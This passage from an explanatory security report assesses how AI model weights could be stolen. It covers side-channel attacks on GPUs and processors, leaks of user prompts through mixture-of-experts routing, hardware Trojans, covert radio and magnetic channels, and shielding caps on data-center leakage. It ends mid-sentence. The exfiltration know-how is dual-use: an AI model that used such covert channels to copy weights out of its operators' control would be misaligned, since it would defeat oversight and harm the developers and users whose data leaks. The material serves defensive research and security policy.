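| AES | – | 16 key bytes | Exact key | Fewer than 10 |
| Small network | 8 | 550,000 | Usable copy | 5,000 |
| Small network | 8 | 550,000 | Exact copy | 150,000 not enough |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | Usable copy | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | Usable copy | 200,000 not enough |

The number of traces needed seems to depend much more on a model's depth than on its size. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18 is almost twice as deep and needs at least ten times as many traces. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of layers. Within VGG-11, they needed 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

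However, the evidence for an exponential law is weak. If the number of traces had kept doubling through all eleven layers, VGG-11 would have needed about 256,000 instead of 20,000. The comparison between networks is based on two measured values and one lower limit, from three different architectures. Deeper networks are clearly harder to recover, but it is much less clear how quickly the difficulty grows beyond 21 layers.

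### Realistic noise

Adding a small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed about a hundredfold. To find a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues recreated the *BarraCUDA* experiment in their simulation and increased the noise until their results matched the published ones. The best match had a noise standard deviation of 850 bit flips. If each bit of a 16-bit register flips at random, the number of flips has a standard deviation of 2, so the noise is about 400 times as large as the signal.

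They then attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0 at this noise level, using real images and 12.24 million traces. They recovered 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer exactly, and 1.74% of the weights in the second. Recovering the whole first layer would therefore take well over ten million traces.

In the run that matched *BarraCUDA*, the attacker recovered 85.76% of the first layer and 76.39% of the second. But that network had random weights and random inputs, and the attacker received the true values of all earlier weights. The later run changed all of these conditions at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop. The noise level is also an indirect estimate for one board and one method. An attack that predicts the combined signal of many threads, as *Kraken* does, would face less noise relative to the signal.

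Recovering a usable copy of the eight-layer network took about 400,000 traces when the noise had a standard deviation of 8. If the number of traces grows with the square of the noise, as it usually does in correlation attacks, a standard deviation of 850 would require about 4.5 billion. By this rough calculation, recording them at *BarraCUDA*'s speed of 20 million traces in ten days would take about six years.

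### Would an approximate copy be enough?

The objection with the best experimental support is that a thief doesn't need every digit of every weight to use a model. In the noise-free simulation, an attacker who counted bit flips needed 5,000 traces to make a copy as accurate as the original, and one who counted the bits equal to 1 needed 20,000. These copies were also nearly as useful as the original for designing adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model give wrong answers. On real hardware, Batina and colleagues had already recovered accurate copies of small networks running on a microcontroller.

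Earlier work had suggested that approximate copies would fail. Horváth and colleagues argued in their survey that errors in early layers spread and accumulate. They added random noise to the weights of trained networks and found that one of them, MobileNet, needed a correlation above 0.9994 between the copied and original weights to keep its accuracy above 77.8%. Mohammadi and colleagues also warn that early errors distort deeper layers.

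Qaiss and colleagues found that small errors tend to disappear. If the true and wrong sums are both negative, ReLU turns both into zero. Rounding also removes small differences. When they changed one weight by the smallest possible step, more than 80% of the running totals matched the originals again within a few additions.

The two findings are compatible because the errors differ in size. The smallest step in a 16-bit number is at most about 0.1% of its value. Even if every weight were wrong by one step, the correlation with the original weights would be about 0.9999995, far above the level MobileNet needed. Rounding collisions produce errors this small. Heavy measurement noise can make the attacker choose a completely wrong candidate, in which case the survey's warning applies.

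A partial copy can also be useful. An attacker can tell where recovery starts to fail because the best candidate no longer stands out from the others. They can keep the layers before that point and train the rest themselves. In the simulations, this took much less training data than starting from scratch, and the more layers were recovered, the less data was needed.

A copy of a large language model with small errors in its weights would probably work, since companies routinely run such models with weights rounded to 8 or even 4 bits. But nobody in this group of studies recovered enough of a language model to test this. Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University, writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, considers exact recovery of large networks practically impossible and recommends that researchers aim for a copy that behaves the same. He suggests collecting coarse information, such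 as the signs of weights or which weights are zero, and learning the rest from data. He acknowledges that this requires some of the original training data, which an attacker may not have.

### Would a small adapter be enough?

Many companies start from a public model and adapt it to their own purposes. A common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the public weights *W* unchanged and learns two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to them:

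$$W' = W + BA$$

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the public model only has to extract the adapter. If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has 16.8 million weights, while the matrices *A* and *B* of a rank-8 adapter together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

This would save a lot of work. Suppose a model has 32 layers with two such adapters in each, for a total of 4.2 million secret weights. At *BarraCUDA*'s rate of six minutes per 16-bit weight, recovering them would take one machine about 48 years, or a thousand machines about two and a half weeks. Recovering all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model would take the thousand machines about 80 years.

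But the adapters are spread over all the layers, so the attacker still has to attack the deep layers. The public weights help by giving the attacker a good estimate of the data reaching each layer. How much they help probably depends on how the company runs the model. If the chip processes *A* and *B* separately, the attacker can target them directly. If the company adds *BA* to *W* beforehand, every weight in *W* changes slightly, and the attacker has to measure these changes.

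In that case, an approximate copy may be of little use, because the attacker already has one: the public model. An error that would be harmless in a stolen copy of the whole model could be as large as the change the attacker is trying to measure.

No side-channel experiment described here has extracted an adapter. The *Kraken* test on a language model targeted ordinary weights. *StolenLoRA* (2025) copied adapters by querying image models and training a substitute on their answers, so it shows that adapters are a plausible target for theft, but not that their weights can be read from physical signals. The argument from small adapters is right about how much work an attacker would save, but the rest of it is untested.

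### Do low-precision weights make it easier?

The fewer bits a weight has, the fewer candidates an attacker must test. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, compared with about 35,000 for a 16-bit weight between −5 and 5. Mohammadi and colleagues say this makes quantized networks, whose weights have been rounded to a few bits, especially vulnerable.

Integers also avoid the rounding problem. A chip typically adds the products of 8-bit weights in a 32-bit register, which stores the sum exactly, so two different weights give different totals unless the input is zero. Qaiss and colleagues acknowledge that integer models may be easier to attack and leave this question to future work.

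The attacks on binary networks in FPGAs and on the 8-bit layer in *Kraken* support the argument for small networks.

On fast hardware, however, smaller weights may be no easier to recover, even though each has fewer possible values, because one result can depend on more of them. The Tensor Core instruction for 8-bit weights can combine up to 16 of them, or 128 bits, the same total as the eight 16-bit weights in *Kraken*'s language model test. An attacker who sees only the final result may therefore have just as many combinations to try. *Kraken* avoided this in its 8-bit experiment by choosing the inputs, which does not work on a language model.

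Horvath and colleagues also point out that quantization reveals some information about the weights before the attacker measures anything. Software often scales each block of weights so that the largest one takes the highest or lowest possible value. The attacker therefore knows that at least one weight in the block has an extreme value, but not which one. In a block of 32 8-bit weights, this rules out about 78% of all combinations, which reduces the information left to recover by only about 2 of the block's 256 bits.

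Quantization does not restore variety in deep layers. If the data passing between layers are also rounded to 8 bits, more of them will be identical, which could make the problem worse. The claim that low precision makes full recovery of large language models feasible is therefore still conjecture.

### Could better methods change the picture?

Qaiss and colleagues expect that better equipment and more traces will not be enough and attackers will need new techniques. One such technique, which already works on small devices, combines radio measurements with a mathematical attack that doesn't have to guess weights one by one (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024, *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*).

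The method relies on ReLU, which treats negative and positive sums differently. The attacker can tell from the radio signal which kind of sum a unit produced, and adjusts the input until the sum is zero, where ReLU switches. Each input found this way gives an equation for the weights.

Suppose a unit calculates $4x_1 + 2x_2 - 8$. The attacker finds that it switches at the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 4). Calling the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the bias *b*, this gives

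$$2w_1 + b = 0, \qquad 4w_2 + b = 0$$

so the two weights and the bias are in the ratio 2 : 1 : −4. The attacker can't tell whether the weights are 4 and 2 or 2 and 1, but this doesn't matter because the next layer can compensate for the difference in scale. The radio signal also reveals on which side of the switching point the unit is active, and this settles the sign.

The researchers copied two whole networks from a microcontroller in this way. One had 1.7 million parameters, and its copy gave the same answer as the original on 93.2% of inputs. The other was a shortened version of MobileNet, and its copy agreed with the original on 88.4% of inputs. This is the best evidence that other side-channel attacks can overcome the limits of correlation power analysis.

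This attack is still far from recovering a language model. It requires a known architecture and ReLU units, whereas many language models use smoother functions with no sharp switching point. The researchers tested it on networks that use 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The attacker also has to make fine adjustments to the inputs, which embeddings prevent, and to recognise the state of a single unit, which is much harder on a GPU that processes thousands of them at once.

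### What a frontier model would take

None of these sources gives a numerical estimate for recovering a frontier model. Qaiss and colleagues say only that their techniques are unlikely to scale to models such as GPT-3 (96 layers) or PaLM (118 layers). Rakin writes in Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can "scalably and predictably" recover the billions of weights in a large language model.

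The failed attack on ResNet-18 used 200,000 traces to target 11 million weights and took about 2,400 GPU-hours, at a published cost of just over 5,000 dollars. As a crude estimate, if cost grows in proportion to the number of weights and the number of traces, the same attack on a model with 70 billion weights would cost about 33 million dollars. With 12.24 million traces, which were not enough to recover even one layer at realistic noise, it would cost about 2 billion dollars. Both estimates cover only the computing and assume trace counts that were already too low for much smaller networks.

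A state might be able to pay that much, so the cost of analysing more weights doesn't alone rule out an attack. Depth is the greater obstacle, because the number of traces needed quadrupled between the 8-layer network and the 11-layer one. If that growth continued, a 21-layer network would need about 2 million noise-free traces and a 96-layer network more than 10²¹, which is too many to record.

The last figure is an extrapolation from two small image classifiers and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, while these classifiers choose among only ten answers, so the language model's deeper layers may keep more of the variety that an attacker needs. A language model also applies each weight to every token in a prompt, which gives the attacker many chances to find a useful input. Researchers could test this without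 special hardware by running the same noise-free simulation on a small language model.

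## The case that partial leakage already matters

An attacker who can't recover a model's weights may still learn its architecture, identify which model someone else is running, or read what people type into it. Exploiting these leaks takes much less access than recovering weights. An attacker can exploit some of them from the next room, and others by renting a share of the same chip. The argument for worrying about them now is that ordinary attackers can exploit them and could use what they learn to help steal the weights. There is good evidence that the access is easy to get, but much weaker evidence that these leaks lead to stolen weights.

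### Architecture from across the room

ModelSpy, the antenna attack mentioned earlier, recovers a network's layers and their settings. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains why it works at a distance. A GPU's memory clock and voltage regulators give off steady radio signals. When the GPU runs a model, each type of layer reads and writes memory in its own pattern, which makes these signals stronger and weaker. AM radio transmits sound in much the same way. The attacker uses these changes in strength to tell where one layer ends and the next begins.

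The attacker uses a neural network to turn the recording into an architecture. It assigns a layer type to every moment of the recording, then estimates each layer's settings, such as the number of attention heads. Training it takes many labelled examples, and radio recordings are slow to collect and label. Software can automatically log a GPU's memory activity, which rises and falls with the radio signal, so Xiao and colleagues trained the network mostly on logs from 2,300 architectures. They then fine-tuned it on radio recordings of another 260 and tested it on 260 more.

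The targets were five consumer Nvidia graphics cards, from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 4060 Ti. With the antenna one metre away, ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of moments in the recording correctly and got 94.0% of the settings right. The 97.6% makes the attack look more accurate than it is, because long layers fill more of the recording than short ones. The reconstructions needed about 14 corrections per 100 layers on average, and about 20 for ResNet-101, a very deep image classifier.

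Xiao and colleagues also tested ModelSpy at different distances on one of the cards. At five metres, it still labelled 86.7% of moments correctly and got 81.7% of the settings right, but at seven metres only 42.3% of labels were correct. A concrete wall made little difference. The attacker needs no login and no contact with the machine, and a single run of the model gives a usable recording. Training on a similar card does help, since only 70.5% of labels were correct on average when Xiao and colleagues trained on one generation of cards and tested on the other.

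None of the five cards is a data center chip. Large language models often run on several GPUs, and Xiao and colleagues leave separating the GPUs' signals to future work. A server hall would also contain many machines giving off similar signals, and a single Wi-Fi router one metre from the target lowered the share of correct labels by 8.7 percentage points. The team recorded a GPU running Llama and could see the model's layers in the signal, but the language model they report reconstructing is BERT, a much smaller model from 2018.

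They suggest two defences. An operator could drown out the signal with radio noise, which might also disrupt Wi-Fi, or run decoy models on the same GPU, which would slow down the real one.

### What an architecture is worth to a thief

Xiao and colleagues call knowledge of the architecture a prerequisite for extracting weights. The attacks described earlier do require it, but it doesn't reveal any of the weights.

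A network's architecture contains far less information than its weights. To show how hard their task is, Xiao and colleagues consider a 100-layer network built from five types of layer, which could have about 10⁷⁰ different layouts. Identifying one of them takes about 232 bits, roughly the size of 15 weights at 16 bits each. ResNet-18, a fairly small network, has 11 million weights, and the simulated attacker in the previous section couldn't make a usable copy of it despite knowing its architecture. An architecture leak therefore removes an obstacle, but rarely the hardest one, and it may not remove any if the company built on a published design.

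The architecture is more clearly useful for fooling a model than for copying it. An attacker can train a substitute with the stolen architecture, find adversarial examples for the substitute, and use them on the real model. Xiao and colleagues tried this on five image classifiers. With ten image categories, the examples fooled the real model 54% of the time on average, compared with 31% when the attacker used a mix of common architectures. An attacker who knew the exact architecture did only slightly better.

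Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* describes another use for a leaked architecture. A thief can train a replica of a model on its answers to many queries, and knowing the architecture should make this faster and cheaper. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. Xiao and colleagues trained the reconstructed architectures from scratch and came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy, but they used the originals' training data, which a thief would not normally have.

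### Spying on a neighbour in the same GPU

A cloud customer can spy remotely on another customer's model. Nvidia's partitioning feature, Multi-Instance GPU, gives each tenant separate cores, memory and cache. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap in this isolation on the H100, a data center GPU.

A GPU runs a model as a long series of short programs called kernels, one for each matrix multiplication or other operation. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launches about 19,000 kernels in a single run. Each launch triggers a memory barrier, which makes the GPU finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. The barrier slows certain memory reads in every partition of the GPU by up to about 0.7%, so a spy who keeps timing their own reads can tell when a neighbour is launching kernels.

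The timing of program launches differs from model to model. Gu and colleagues recorded 20 small language models 300 times each, for three seconds at a time, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 94%. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

The rhythm also reveals the length of a reply, because a language model writes one token at a time. For GPT-Neo replies of 30 to 100 tokens, the spy found the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. The model reads all of a prompt's tokens at once, so the spy could only estimate a prompt's length to within about 15 tokens.

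The attack works from an ordinary customer account. It doesn't reveal the weights or the text, and it only recognises models the spy has recorded beforehand. Gu and colleagues assumed the neighbour handles one request at a time. On a busier server, the spy might see several replies end at different times but couldn't tell which reply belonged to which prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that customers mostly use partitions for light work, where single requests are common. By the same reasoning, the attack is unlikely to affect a frontier model that fills many whole GPUs.

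Gu and colleagues reported the problem to Nvidia in June 2025. Nvidia gave them no details of a fix for the H100's generation, but said its newer Blackwell chips isolate partitions better, which weakens the signal. The attack fails on the older A100 because that chip doesn't trigger a barrier when it launches a program. The team could not test AMD's similar partitioning feature. AMD said it would advise customers to follow its existing security guidance.

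Blocking this one channel would not be enough. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* lists several others that reveal much the same information. An attack called Energon used a GPU's power and temperature readings to identify a language model's family and settings. Nvidia afterwards recommended turning off those readings on partitioned GPUs and in confidential computing, its system for protecting data from the machine's operator. Another attack, Veiled Pathways, identified the model from traffic on the link between the GPU and the rest of the computer.

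A spy who identifies a public model can download its weights and has no need to steal them. If a company has adapted a public model, the name of that model gives the spy the starting point for recovering the adapter, though no one has yet recovered an adapter from physical signals. The method can't identify a private model that the spy has never recorded.

### Which weights are zero

In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) learned something about the weights themselves from timing alone. They attacked AMX, a matrix unit in Intel's Xeon server processors that works faster when the numbers it multiplies are zero. A test program with 1,000 matrix multiplications took about 54,000 clock cycles when none of the numbers in an operand were zero, 46,000 when half were, and 39,000 when all were.

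Suppose a network has the four secret weights 5, 0, 3 and 0. The attacker picks a random pattern of zero and non-zero inputs, then times the network on both that pattern and its opposite.

| Non-zero inputs | Opposite pattern | Slower pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 2 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | neither |

A pattern is slower when more of its non-zero inputs are multiplied by non-zero weights. The attacker ignores ties and counts how often each input was non-zero in the slower pattern. Inputs 1 and 3 were non-zero every time, so their weights are not zero. Inputs 2 and 4 don't affect the timing, so over many patterns they would be non-zero in the slower one about half the time, and the attacker concludes that their weights are zero.

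Dizani and colleagues tested this attack on 64 weights in a single-layer network. They correctly identified whether a weight was zero for 60% of the weights after five minutes, and for all of them after 50 minutes. The attacker needs an ordinary account on the same server and must be able to send inputs to the model and time its responses. The attack doesn't reveal the size or sign of the nonzero weights.

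The attack is also very slow for a large model. Learning 64 yes-or-no answers in 50 minutes is about 77 bits an hour, and at that rate a model with 70 billion weights would take about 100,000 years. The attacker has to choose the inputs to the layer, which is impossible in a language model and difficult in any layer after the first. The answers may also be of little use, because few weights in an ordinary trained model are exactly zero unless its developer has removed the least important ones or rounded them all to a few bits.

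Zeros are the kind of coarse information that Rakin suggests collecting as a first step towards a copy, but nobody has yet shown that zeros found by timing make a large model easier to copy. The experiment does show that the timing of a commercial server chip can depend on the weights, and that an attacker can measure this without a probe.

Intel confirmed the findings after Dizani and colleagues reported them in May 2024. The researchers could measure the difference clearly only when the matrix unit had been idle for a while, so they propose keeping it powered up. This would increase power consumption by 2.6% to 12.3%.

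### Mixture-of-experts models and what users type

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which layers contain smaller subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The other experts stay idle, which saves computation. But the choice of experts depends on the text, so someone who can see which experts are working can learn about the text.

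Nuriyev and Kulp studied gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. It has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and the router picks four experts per layer for every token. The number of possible choices in one layer is

$$\binom{32}{4} = 35{,}960$$

which is about 15 bits of information, or 363 bits over all 24 layers. The router makes some choices much more often than others, and Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the true figure is at most 206 bits. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits, so the list of experts has ample room to give the token away.

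To test this, they ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text, recorded which experts it used, and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from those records. On new passages of 32 tokens, the second network recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that looked at each token separately recovered 63.1%, so the surrounding tokens help a lot.

The experiment started from complete and correct lists of experts. Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure power, radio emissions or timing, and they say they assume the attacker has obtained the lists. When they replaced some entries at random to imitate measurement errors, the decoder recovered fewer tokens but still worked. They did not test the decoder on lists from only some of the layers, or on a different model from the one used to train it.

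A real sensor would probably also miss some of the information in these lists. The model in the experiment read each passage all at once, as a model does with a user's prompt. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software groups tokens by expert at this stage, so an observer can see how many tokens each expert handled but not which ones. When the model writes its reply, it processes one token at a time, and the observer might get a separate list for each. The decoder is therefore better suited to spying on replies than on prompts.

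### From a measured signal to text

Ding and colleagues measured the use of experts on real hardware before Nuriyev and Kulp's study. They used software side channels, such as the traces a program leaves in a processor's cache and the performance counters that record how much work a GPU does. On DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a model with 64 experts per layer, they report a 92.8% success rate in reconstructing replies and 99.8% in inferring patients' private inputs from healthcare records.

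Their attacker needs considerable access. On a CPU, the attacker's program must run on the same core as the model and share its software library. On a GPU, the attacker needs permission to read the performance counters. Gu and colleagues point out that Nvidia's profiling tools typically require special privileges and that security-sensitive facilities turn them off.

Their own timing attack avoids this requirement but reveals less. From a neighbouring partition, they could tell apart 20 prompts of equal length given to a small mixture-of-experts model, with an F1 score of 99%. They had recorded all 20 prompts in advance, so the attack can only recognise known text.

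*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes another timing signal in Intel's AMX unit. The unit powers down in stages when idle, and waking it takes up to 20,000 extra clock cycles. A program on the same core can therefore detect how recently the model used the unit. The paper reports identifying the chosen expert with 100% accuracy, but the method depends on experts doing different amounts of work, for example because some are larger than others. Intel confirmed the problem, and the server maker Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants. Fixing the remaining variants would increase power consumption by up to 12%.

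*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* came closest with a physical signal, the power draw of a shared A100, in a November 2026 experiment. The GPU processed a person's private session together with 15 copies of a reference session. The more the private session's experts differed from the reference session's, the more experts had to run and the longer the power draw stayed high.

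From these durations, the spy estimated the age of the person who wrote the private text. The average error was 7.8 years, or 9.6 years in a more realistic version of the test. Always guessing the median age gave an average error of 11.3 years. Each estimate in the more accurate version took more than five minutes of repeated requests. The signal shows that routing affects the power draw of a data center GPU, but it measures only how many extra experts ran, which is much less information than a list of the experts that handled each token.

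Text can also leak from a model that doesn't use routing. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a radio probe close to a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a version of Llama with about a billion weights and no experts. To choose each token, the model multiplies a list of 2,048 numbers, which reflects the text so far, by a large table of weights, and the radio signal depends on the numbers in the list.

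Alhalawani and colleagues could tell with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model was writing. For words they had not trained on, their top 100 guesses, from a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, included the right token 67% of the time. They had collected more than 2,400 recordings of each training word, always as the second word of the reply. Ordinary conversation would be harder to read, as would the output of a GPU serving many people at once.

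None of these studies recovered a list of experts from a physical signal and then used that list to reconstruct readable text. Each step has some support, but the evidence comes from different hardware and different kinds of access.

These attacks also threaten a model's users more than its developer. To train a decoder, the attacker needs examples of text paired with the experts that the text activates. The easiest way to get them is to run the same model, which is simple when the weights are public. If the weights are secret, the attacker would need internal logs or a closely related model. The routing attack is therefore easiest for someone who already has the weights.

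Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting lists of experts as carefully as the text itself, and suggest adding dummy work so that the experts look alike from outside. *CipherGenome* (2026) measures the overhead of this approach for a mixture-of-experts model that analyses DNA. Using only the number of tokens each expert received, a classifier picked the right source genome out of 16 in 54.9% of cases, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Padding all the experts in a layer to the same number of tokens reduced this to 8.9% but required 38% more processing slots. Removing the leak completely took 2.71 times the resources of running without padding. Padding could also interfere with safety monitoring, since *RouteScan* (2026) uses the same counts to detect harmful use.

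## How much a compromised machine could transmit, and how shielding limits it

An attacker who can alter a machine before its owner receives it can make it read its own memory and send the exact bits of the weights, instead of inferring them from faint signals. Rounding and depth, which make accidental leakage so hard to exploit, no longer matter, and the main obstacle is how fast the machine can transmit undetected. IAPS counts tampering with hardware, cables, cooling and power systems before installation among the neglected threats to AI data centers.

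### A Trojan in a Wi-Fi device

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) built one that leaks a model from a wireless device. They assume the attacker is, or works with, the company that designs or manufactures the chip. The Trojan copies the weights from memory and hides one byte of them in the opening part of each Wi-Fi frame, which ordinary receivers use to synchronise and then discard. The owner's connection works as well as before. An attacker within Wi-Fi range, about 30 to 50 metres indoors, collects the bytes with a modified receiver.

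Barbaza and colleagues calculate that a device transmitting continuously could send 3,105 bytes per second, or about 25 kilobits per second (kb/s). They tested four models: a digit reader, an object detector, a gesture recogniser and an image classifier called MobileNetV3-Large. At that rate, the smallest version of the digit reader (61 kilobytes) takes 20 seconds to send, and MobileNetV3-Large (22 megabytes) takes just under two hours.

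With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million arrived wrong, and every copied model was as accurate as its original after a single transmission. With the weakest signal that still supports fast Wi-Fi, about 7 bits in 10,000 were wrong, which is more than 120,000 wrong bits for MobileNetV3-Large. One wrong bit in the exponent of a floating-point number can change a weight enormously, and at that error rate only the 8-bit digit-recognition model kept its accuracy. The attacker can correct the errors by collecting several copies and taking a majority vote on each bit. Nine copies were enough for all the models, and collecting nine copies of the largest would take about 18 hours.

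The prototype had no AI accelerator because the radio board had no room for one, and the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The experiment shows that the radio channel works, but it doesn't test the connection from an accelerator's memory to the transmitter.

The Trojan would be hard to find. It increased the share of the chip's logic in use by about one percentage point, and most methods of detecting Trojans need the original design or a clean chip for comparison, which a buyer doesn't have. A classifier trained on recordings of known covert channels can recognise this one but may miss a new design. *HAMLOCK* describes another Trojan for AI chips, which makes a model give wrong answers rather than leaking its weights. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the HAMLOCK Trojan adds at most about 0.1% to the chip's area.

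### From a wireless device to a data center

This method would be much harder to use in a data center. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights is about 3,200 times as large as the biggest one in the experiment, and would take about 260 days to send at the Trojan's speed. Data center servers also communicate through cables, so there is no ordinary Wi-Fi traffic to hide the signal in. The attacker would have to add a transmitter or make an existing part act as one.

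Software alone can make a GPU transmit data. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) describes a program that varies a GPU's workload so that the magnetic field around its power cable carries a message. The program needs only ordinary user permissions, and the magnetic sensor that picks up the signal costs about 3 dollars. On three consumer graphics cards, the program sent more than 130 bits per second with error rates between 1.2% and 3%. The signal passed through a 25-centimetre concrete wall and out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

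The magnetic channel is slow and has a short range. At 35 centimetres, 5.5% of bits were wrong even at a lower speed. The researchers used it to steal a 256-byte private key, which takes about 50 seconds with error correction. Sending the 70 billion weights at 133 bits per second would take 133 years. The same program also modulates radio emissions from the GPU's memory, which the researchers received 14 metres away, but a metal enclosure would block those.

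### The limit on any channel

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which any sender can transmit information reliably through a noisy channel:

$$C = B \log_2(1 + \mathrm{SNR})$$

Here *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and SNR is the signal power divided by the noise power. If the signal and noise are equally strong, the logarithm is 1, and a band one gigahertz wide can carry one gigabit per second.

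Suppose a defender wants to hold that band to 1 kb/s. Solving for the signal-to-noise ratio gives

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 2^{C/B} - 1 = 2^{0.000001} - 1 \approx 6.9 \times 10^{-7}$$

Engineers usually express such ratios in decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten. This ratio is about −62 decibels, so the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. A limit of 5 kb/s requires a ratio of about −55 decibels.

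When the signal is this weak, capacity is nearly proportional to signal power, so halving the power roughly halves the maximum rate. Spreading the signal over a wider band doesn't help the sender if the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, because the wider band also contains more noise. Since no encoding can exceed the capacity, a defender who knows how strong the signal and noise are at the receiver can limit the leak without predicting how the attacker will encode the data.

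### Large models and small secrets

The table shows how long different secrets take to send at three speeds. The first is the magnetic channel's speed. The second is a cap that MIRI uses as an example. The third is the speed of the fastest radio channel in MIRI's survey that needs no hidden hardware, only a computer's ordinary memory chips.

| Secret | Bits | 133 bits per second | 5 kb/s | 300 kb/s |
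|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 128 | 1 second | 0.03 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| Adapter with 50 million 16-bit weights | 800 million | 70 days | 44 hours | 44 minutes |
| 70 billion weights, compressed to 1.15 bits each | 80.5 billion | 19 years | 6 months | 3 days |
| 70 billion 8-bit weights | 560 billion | 133 years | 3.5 years | 22 days |
| 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights | 28.8 trillion | 6,900 years | 183 years | 3 years |

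A cap of 5 kb/s protects a large model well, but a compromised machine could still leak an adapter in under two days, and passwords, keys and short documents almost at once. If a thief has already copied an encrypted file of weights by some other route, leaking the key is enough to expose the weights.

The compressed model in the table comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies need compressed models to run quickly, which limits how far they can compress them. A thief can compress much further and repair the damage afterwards with more training. Brown and colleagues compressed a language model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random weights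 and the same extra training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights.

Brown and colleagues also estimate the chance that a thief finishes before anyone notices. If the daily chance of detection is *p* and the transfer takes *T* days, it is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-p)^T$$

They assume *p* is 0.1%. At 5 kb/s, the thief would have a 27% chance of getting the uncompressed 70-billion-weight model out and an 83% chance of getting the compressed one out.

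It is less clear whether larger models still work after such compression. A 7-billion-weight model's score on the same test fell from 70.5% to 61.2%, even at a milder 2.26 bits per weight, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues, however, compressed Llama 3 70B to 0.1 bits per weight with very little numerical error. That version would take 16 days to send at 5 kb/s. They didn't test whether it still worked as a language model, so the 16-day figure is more a sign of possible risk than an estimate of how long a working model would take to send.

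Brown and colleagues tried three ways to protect the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. The second defence regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces sent at different times don't fit together. A thief can undo part of this, but recovering the entire model proved much harder than recovering one layer. They prefer the third, a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was stored. The watermark survived further training, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it, and it only helps after the theft.

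### Retrofitting a data center

In May 2026 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to impose such a cap on existing data centers to help enforce an international agreement. A verifier can rely on monitoring the network links only if the prover has no other way to move data in or out. MIRI would tolerate a few kilobits per second because this is far too slow for separate groups of machines to train a model together, and because blocking all transmission would cost much more.

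Its survey shows how many routes a defender has to close.

| Route | Reported or estimated speed | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Radio from ordinary memory chips | 300 kb/s close up, 100 kb/s through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure, jamming, sensors |
| Power cables | 1 kb/s using software alone, several megabits per second with added hardware | Filters, added noise |
| Ultrasound through air | 180 kb/s at 6 metres | Metal sheets, bends in air ducts |
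| Ultrasound through metal | 17 megabits per second through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps, vibration-damping mounts |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kb/s (estimate) | Grounding, a break in the water column |

The example design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight server racks. The millimetre-thick steel is more than adequate, because a radio wave at the frequency of the memory-chip attack loses about 9 decibels for every 7 micrometres of steel it passes through. Most of the leakage would come through the openings for cables, air and water. Some enclosures built to an American intelligence standard weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, but AI racks need far more power and cooling than those enclosures allow for.

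Jammers inside the enclosure add noise, and sensors check for signals that shouldn't be there. The verifier controls both, so it can pause the jammers at unpredictable moments or subtract the known noise from the sensor readings. Commodity radios have removed 39 decibels of their own jamming by subtraction. The attacker therefore needs a signal that the receiver can detect through the jamming but the sensors can't detect when the jamming is paused or subtracted.

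MIRI combines these defences in one formula:

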